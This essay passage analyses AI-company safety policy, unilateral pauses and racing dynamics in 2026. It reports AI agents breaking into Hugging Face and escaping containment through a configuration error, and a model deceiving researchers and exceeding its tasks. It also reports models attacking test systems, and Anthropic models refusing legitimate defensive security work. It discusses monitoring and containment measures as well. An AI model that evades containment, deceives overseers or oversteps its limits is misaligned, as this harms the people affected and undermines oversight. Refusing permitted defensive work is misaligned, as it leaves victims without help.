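Companies can also drop voluntary measures after the campaign for them has ended. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford notes that Google formally dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Anthropic similarly withdrew its implied promise to pause. Citizens who had relied on either promise would have had to start organizing from scratch.

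But a single company's safeguard should do little to reduce demand for a law. In the earlier three-company example, a law requiring the filter everywhere would still prevent another 81 units of harm after A adopted it, so a campaign that cost the equivalent of 30 units would still be worthwhile. If all three companies adopted the filter voluntarily, the law would seem to add nothing, and the campaign would collapse.

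Experiments on public opinion support the same conclusion. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not what legislatures did, though officials were among those affected.

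This suggests that the White House Accord is a bigger threat to AI legislation than anything Anthropic did alone. It covers six large companies and has a president's endorsement, so a lawmaker could plausibly believe that the problem was already being handled. There is no evidence so far that it has had this effect.

The history of safety frameworks is consistent with voluntary adoption either helping or delaying regulation. Adoption didn't prevent regulation, since California and New York passed laws after most leading developers already had frameworks. But both states based their laws on those frameworks after stricter proposals had failed. The frameworks may have made the modest laws possible, or they may have given politicians a comfortable alternative to strict ones. If Karnofsky is right that there was little political appetite for strict rules anyway, the first explanation is more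 likely.

Companies can also influence regulation by lobbying, and a good safety record may make lawmakers more willing to listen. In 2026, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the leaked draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. He added that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 when this was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

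Thomas proposes giving the Frontier Model Forum a role in AI like that of FINRA, the industry body that American stockbrokers must join. This would use companies' knowledge without depending on their goodwill. FINRA writes binding rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can bring minor rule changes into force at once, and the agency then has 60 days to reverse them. Membership of the Forum would also be compulsory, so no developer could gain an advantage by skipping a safeguard the others had agreed on.

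FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, though, and an AI version might have a dozen, each with far more political influence than a typical stockbroker. To keep these firms from writing rules that suit themselves, Thomas recommends independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to overrule the industry.

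## Can one company's pause buy time?

Laws and industry standards take months or years to write, and a dangerous AI capability may arrive sooner. A company that stops training its models, or finishes one and holds it back, could give everyone else more time to prepare. How much more depends mainly on how far ahead the company is, and the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

### How a lead limits a pause

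Suppose that the leading developer is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *d* months. If the rival keeps working at the same pace, the next capability arrives later by

min(*d*, *L*)

which means the smaller of the two. The table applies this to leads of three months and one month.

| Lead | Pause | Delay to the next capability | Where the company ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Two and a half months ahead |
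| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks ahead |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months behind |

A pause by the leading developer stops delaying the frontier once a rival catches up. A developer that was never in the lead can't delay the frontier by pausing, though it still avoids accidents with its own models.

The *d* in the formula is the delay to the company's own next capability, which may be shorter or longer than the pause. A company that stops one stage of training can continue other research and catch up afterward. But if engineers have to rebuild the systems that training runs on, some work may still be on hold weeks after the pause ends.

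Rivals don't necessarily keep the same pace, either. They read the leader's papers, see from its products what is possible, and sometimes train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. Suppose that a share *s* of the rival's speed comes from this, that it dries up during the pause, and that the leader was about to reach the next capability when it stopped. The delay is then

min(*d*, *L* / (1 − *s*))

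With a three-month lead and *s* equal to one third, the rival needs four and a half months to catch up. A six-month pause therefore gains four and a half months and leaves the company only a month and a half behind. If the rival depended completely on the company, it would make no progress until the company started again.

A pause could also speed up the rival, for instance by letting it hire the leader's frustrated staff. If the rival worked a quarter faster, it would catch up in 2.4 months.

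If a rival learns mainly from released models, a training pause won't slow it until the date the next model would have come out. Delaying a release slows such a rival more than a pause that leaves the release date unchanged.

### How long are the leads?

Outsiders can't measure these leads well because developers don't release everything they have. A developer knows what its own unreleased model can do, but it can compare that model only with what rivals have made public.

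In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, LessWrong contributor CA23 (2026) expected Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead it could use. This is one commentator's forecast, not a measurement of the current gap. If it is roughly right, a two-week pause by Anthropic would delay the frontier by two weeks, and a six-month pause by less than a month.

CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pausing to "burn its lead" on alignment research. One problem is that racing may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and the company may have a lead of only a few weeks when it pauses.

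If several companies pause together, *L* becomes the gap between the group and the first capable developer outside it. If all the leading American companies paused, that developer would probably be Chinese, but it could also be someone building on an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after its release. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

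A lead in resources may matter too. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. That lead should limit how fast Chinese developers can catch up, but it is hard to convert into months. Some people want governments to increase *L* directly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the US lead over China to buy more time to manage the risks.

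### Who can use the time?

The company that pauses can make the best use of a few weeks, because it can repair its own systems without anyone's permission. Alignment research takes longer than that. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

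He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to study, so extra time is more useful now.

Lifland doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. But even if Amodei is right that a year or two is enough, a company with a one-month lead can't provide that much time on its own.

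Even without a pause in training, people who defend computer systems can benefit from a restricted release, in which a company at first gives a model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to selected users. Anthropic restricted Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

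OpenAI did something similar with Astra, its most capable model for hacking. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the first testers with full access included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI wouldn't name the organizations.

The defenders' head start lasts until attackers get an equally capable model from any developer. Suppose a company plans to open its model to everyone after six months, but a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after two. Defenders then have two months. If it takes three months to find the flaws, write the patches and get people to install them, many systems will still be vulnerable when the rival's model comes out.

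OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI may briefly favor defense. It also lists decades-old problems, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance. Maintainers would still need funding to fix the flaws that AI helps them find.

There is some evidence that early access reveals problems worth fixing. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about, and the company began reporting them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes how, in separate tests, the model broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

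Restrictions can also hurt defenders. While Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents in July, it tried to use Anthropic's models, which refused to help because the work looked like hacking. According to Forlini, Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open Chinese model. Hugging Face was an obvious target, but a list of defenders approved in advance could easily leave out the next victim.

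A restricted release also does nothing about accidents inside the company, which still has the full model and can use it to build the next one.

Governments are the slowest to use the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes a day to say hello. In August 2026, the Trump administration was still working out how it would evaluate models before release. Axios reported that companies didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. Officials could test one model in a few weeks, but they couldn't pass a law that quickly.

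### Astra and the August pause

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided task by task what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

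A second reason to slow down emerged on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

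On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and said the safeguards were now good enough for a release.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that most of the company's work continued, including smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers. It was still the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

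The company used the time mainly to secure its research systems. It separated risky work from the internet more strictly, so that breaking through one barrier would no longer be enough to reach it. It removed shared services that agents might exploit, and it began using its own models to attack the barriers in simulations. It also extended its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest.

OpenAI reported that Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and Sol refused 59%.

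The pause can't fully explain these results. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running lines of alignment research, some of which concerned the earliest stage of training. The results also come from the company's own tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

The costs are only partly known. Astra's release slipped by an unspecified number of weeks. Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the cost of leaving the big training run idle. The new monitoring is a continuing expense.

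If OpenAI was ahead of its rivals in August, its two-week pause could have delayed the frontier by up to two weeks. Noahpinion puts the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. At that rate, a two-week delay would leave those capabilities about 6% lower on any given date than otherwise. If Anthropic was level or ahead, the pause didn't delay the frontier. Either way, the repairs made another escape from OpenAI less likely, which was probably worth more than a two-week delay.

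### Why did OpenAI stop?

The Hugging Face break-in makes it hard to treat the August pause as voluntary restraint. OpenAI had just lost control of some of its agents, and it didn't learn of the attack until a week later. A company in that position has good reasons to stop and fix its systems, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI.

OpenAI's explanations differ. In August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson said that Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

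Other events added to the pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that recent security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had alarmed people, and that members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also told the White House about its plan to delay Astra.

OpenAI's safety framework probably had some effect of its own. In it, OpenAI had committed to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold, and it restricted work on Astra within a day of deciding that Astra might have reached that threshold. Astra had not taken part in the July attack, so this part of the slowdown is easier to credit to the framework. But the attack had also made everyone at OpenAI more alert to what a model with such abilities could do.

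Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and pointed to its August Risk Report, according to The Next Web. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

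### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic's position changed less than a month later. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

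He told other companies not to dismiss the attack as OpenAI's failure, since others, including Anthropic, had had milder incidents. He said every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to them.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets embedded evaluators check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
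3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down. Evaluators could later check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but Anthropic hadn't made one. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because a company with a short lead gains little time by slowing down alone.

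Amodei expected the third step to be hardest for recursive self-improvement, where he wanted a "speed limit". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports his argument that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

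### Agreement in words and in conduct

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, replied that "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data center capacity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

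Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had already promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress in capabilities.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump also objected. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A common limit could well benefit a company already among the leaders, but Palihapitiya's suspicion doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

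The others agreed more easily because "pacing" can mean many things. Amodei wrote that it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. By that standard, almost any expensive safeguard counts as pacing. Outsiders also can't check whether a company is pacing, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone without the safeguard.

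OpenAI did make one commercial sacrifice when it said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay doesn't directly slow its research, but it may spare the company some shareholder pressure to release models quickly.

### The second pause

OpenAI paused again eight days after Amodei's essay. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

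OpenAI announced the pause several days after it began, and hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* therefore linked the pause to those incidents. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

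The escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its biggest training run under the August rules, which were supposed to keep a single failure from opening a way to the internet. Either the rules had a gap or OpenAI hadn't finished applying them, since in August it had only started to implement some of them. The first pause evidently wasn't long enough for the company to solve the problem.

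The second set of repairs went further by removing live internet access from frontier training and having OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and now requires separate reviews before a research model goes to staff and before it goes to the public. On 23 October, it announced that training had resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

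OpenAI kept releasing products in the meantime. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week it announced the pause (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). A rival that learns mainly from OpenAI's released models would have had plenty of new material.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Gangwar writes that the launch was due in October and that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

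Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. Reports differ on how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release the model.

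OpenAI gave up a product it had been preparing to sell, which is stronger evidence of restraint than Altman's agreement with Amodei. But the company may also have had other motives. It made the decision the day before AI executives went to Washington to sign the White House Accord, while it was under scrutiny for its agents' behavior. Selling an agent that deceives its users would also have been commercially risky.

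Withholding the model protected customers from it, but the capability already existed inside OpenAI. The decision did not slow rivals working on similar models. It gave OpenAI time to work on the model's faults, but it gave others time only to the extent that rivals were behind.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic

Anthropic eventually adopted a small slowdown of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) lists a waiting period among the company's voluntary measures. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a "first small step".

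If Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model, the model after it will probably be delayed by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. After two weeks without it, researchers are behind by 2.8 days of work at the old pace, which they can make up in about 2.3 days with the new model. The delay is longer when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is also when a waiting period matters most.

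Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise hopelessly inadequate. He had previously compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought 85 was more accurate than 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. The six waiting periods would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter if researchers kept working with older models.

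The waiting period could still be useful as a trial. If Anthropic shows that it can keep such a rule and that outsiders can verify its compliance, other companies or a government could adopt a longer one. Evaluators with access to the company's research would be well placed to do this verification.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has not been consistent about pausing. In February it withdrew its implied promise to pause, and in June, according to Axios, it called for a global pause.

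Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly for the weeks it would gain. He thinks a pause would also show China that the United States is serious, which could help the two countries negotiate a slowdown lasting much longer than either one's lead. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. That pace would again depend on the size of its lead.

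## Does unilateral restraint cede the frontier?

A company that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind. The main objection to unilateral restraint starts here. If the company that overtakes it is less careful, the world has swapped a careful leader for a careless one. The same could happen, more slowly, with any safeguard that costs enough. The argument has five premises:

1. The safeguard costs the company real speed or sales.
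2. Its rivals don't slow down in response.
3. The companies that gain are less careful.
4. A leading position gives a company influence over safety.
5. Losing that position does more harm than the safeguard's indirect value does good.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The premises aren't independent, because a safeguard that slows a company down more also does more damage to its position, but a single weak premise still weakens the conclusion.

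### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made the best-known version of the argument that unilateral restraint cedes the frontier when it rewrote its safety framework. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, which implied pausing if it couldn't. The new framework separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

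The old policy started from strong protections, which Anthropic could lower if competitors lagged. Williams and Freund point out that the new one starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same protections in practice, but under the old policy Anthropic had to justify doing less.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy to prepare for something it considered likely, so the change shows what its leaders believed about the premises but provides little evidence that they were right.

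Karnofsky gave a more political defense. He thought that if Anthropic alone paused in 2026, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that the pause would energize other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. He wrote that some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In Askell and colleagues' terms, no amount of trust would persuade such rivals to cooperate.

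He also argued that the leader of a race can most credibly propose a truce. A rival that expects to win has little reason to accept limits, and a company that has already stopped and fallen behind would be proposing a truce from a weak position. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace fits this account fairly well, since his company was at the frontier and OpenAI's chief executive agreed within days. But the argument also gives a company a reason to keep racing while it is ahead. It supports restraint only if the leader eventually offers a truce that requires it to give something up.

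Karnofsky could imagine circumstances that would justify a lone pause, but he doubted that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a good commitment. He thought that when a company first believes its models are dangerous, it is unlikely to be able to convince anyone else. He also denied that Anthropic had decided to go ahead whatever the risk. If it did proceed with a high-risk model, it would have to use its Risk Report to compare the model and its protections with those of competitors and to explain what it had done to warn the public.

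Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, keep it and invoke the exception for careless rivals, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, because invoking the exception would tempt the company to argue that its model added little risk even when this wasn't true. But they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause could have prompted others to act. They added that if no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

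### OpenAI's clause for careless rivals

OpenAI had prepared for the same problem ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of risk, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
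- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The second condition depends on displacement. In the earlier three-company example, A's filter reduced the total expected harm from 100 units to 91. If A removed it, the result of OpenAI's test would depend on whether the 9 extra units counted as a "meaningful" increase. OpenAI's leaders would make that judgment themselves, after hearing from an internal advisory group.

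The fourth condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If the careless rival blocks 10% of misuse and OpenAI blocks 90%, OpenAI could drop to 15% and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer adopted the clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above the level of the weakest company. The drop would stop there because the weakest company can't claim to be more protective than anyone. Only the second condition could prevent such a drop.

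*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily.

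The clause's third condition would require OpenAI to announce any use of it, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI applied the framework to Astra in September, but this did not test the clause, which applies only if a rival reaches that point first.

### What the critics answered

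One reply is that a company stops being careful if it matches careless rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better. If they weren't, he saw no point in Anthropic losing its relevance when its models added no further risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that "reality does not grade on a curve". He argued that matching the least responsible major rival would be no comfort, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when competitors' models are dangerous too.

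Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to do much better than that, and so far it has. It kept its weapons classifiers and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. He complained that outsiders now have to rely on the company's good judgment, because it has shown it will withdraw a commitment that becomes too burdensome.

Critics also attack the words "less careful". They argue that a company's care depends on what it does, so a company that gives up its limits to keep pace with a reckless rival becomes more like that rival. A company's judgment that its rivals are less careful is also self-serving. Anthropic presents itself in its policy as the responsible developer that must not fall behind, and OpenAI assumes in its clause that it will be the more protective one, so each has a reason to keep going when the other stops. Their leaders and many of their employees also stand to make a great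 deal of money if their company stays ahead.

The complaint about trust concerns how Anthropic's staff described the commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company "to a mast". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, argued that staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly conceded the point. He wrote that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment.

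Habryka nevertheless thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it could never have followed. Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. Both argued that the company should still face consequences, because only the fear of public anger had enforced the promise.

The damage could extend beyond Anthropic. A company that sees a competitor drop a burdensome promise should think others less likely to cooperate, which makes the next agreement harder to reach. This is a reason to avoid both making promises a company won't keep and dropping promises it has made, so the objection has a drawback that its five premises leave out.

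### What a mathematical race predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of the problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

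A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only with a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as

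*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

A leader can therefore sustain more safety when its lead is larger or the teams dislike each other less. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it can sustain a safety level of at most 0.4, so even the safest stable outcome carries a 60% chance of disaster. The table shows what happens if the leader chooses 0.8 instead.

| Leader's safety | Second team's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
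|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Second team | 80% |
| 0.8 | Just under 0.6 | Second team | About 40% |

In the second row, the rival sticks to its original plan, and the objection is right: the leader's restraint loses the race and makes a disaster more likely. In the third row, the rival sees that the leader has slowed down and takes more care, because it can now do so and still win. The leader still loses, but the world is safer than if the leader had raced. The outcome depends on whether the rival stays careless when it no longer needs to be, which depends on the rival's character or on how well it can see what the leader is doing.

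Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and that additional teams and information about capabilities can too. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance is 67%, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions. This is a reason for companies to be careful about publishing how capable their unreleased models are, though it doesn't apply to information about their safeguards.

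The model favors the objection in several ways. It assumes that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and safety always slows a team down. Real AI companies sell competing products for years, and a company in second place still has customers, researchers and a chance to catch up. But the model also leaves out the objection's third premise, since its teams cut corners because of the race and none is careless by nature.

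### Does restraint cost speed or sales?

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the best recent test of the first premise. The company did give something up. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it moved resources toward safety in August. Altman said in September that this shift would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI has also said its pause of training and evaluation hurt its competitive position.

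OpenAI stayed at the frontier despite both pauses and a cancelled model. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked Fable 5.2 first. OpenAI was therefore close to the lead and perhaps slightly behind.

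Nobody knows where OpenAI would have been without the pauses. They were short, and much of its other work continued. The effects may also take time to appear. *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in August Altman still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones. The release of a model that was nearly finished before a pause is weak evidence of how much the pause set a company back.

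Sales are just as hard to interpret. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A model delayed by safety work was evidently still in demand. But when a company is already turning customers away, it loses sales by using computing power for monitoring, a cost that percentages can hide.

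OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic commercially before it paused, so the pause did not create Anthropic's lead. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion.

Anthropic's growth counts against a broad version of the premise that unilateral restraint cedes the frontier. Since May 2025 the company had run weapons classifiers, which wrongly refuse some requests and add computing costs. Its annualized revenue had still passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Liu. In November it held the largest initial public offering on record and was valued at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported.

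This shows that a company can run costly safeguards and still grow extremely fast, but not that the safeguards helped. Customers may have bought Anthropic's models only because they were among the best available. Supporters of the objection can cite the same figures in their favor, because in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it never stopped to let anyone catch up. Its success is evidence that filters and security controls are affordable, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a long pause.

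### Do rivals keep going?

Unilateral restraint mostly does cede the frontier. Anthropic didn't pause when OpenAI did in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with the view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. A company that believes this has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, to speed up when a leader slows down.

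The whole frontier briefly showed signs of slowing. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that it seemed "sort of paused", and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement, but the White House was planning to vet new models before release, and several AI leaders had endorsed a proposal for a body to test them.

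If Siegler was right, that shared pressure probably explains more of the lull than OpenAI's example does. Siegler's claim was also only an impression formed over a few weeks. Gaps between releases have many causes, and outsiders can't easily tell a company struggling with a training run from one being careful. Some of the Chinese internet users Liu quotes suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for disappointing results.

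A rival could also slow down by agreement. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with other developers, according to Siddiqui. OpenAI has since said that pacing the frontier requires both collective action among companies and government measures. But smaller developers have less reason to agree. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. The second premise therefore looks sound for now, and will probably remain so for any developer that thinks it is gaining ground.

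### Who gains, and are they less careful?

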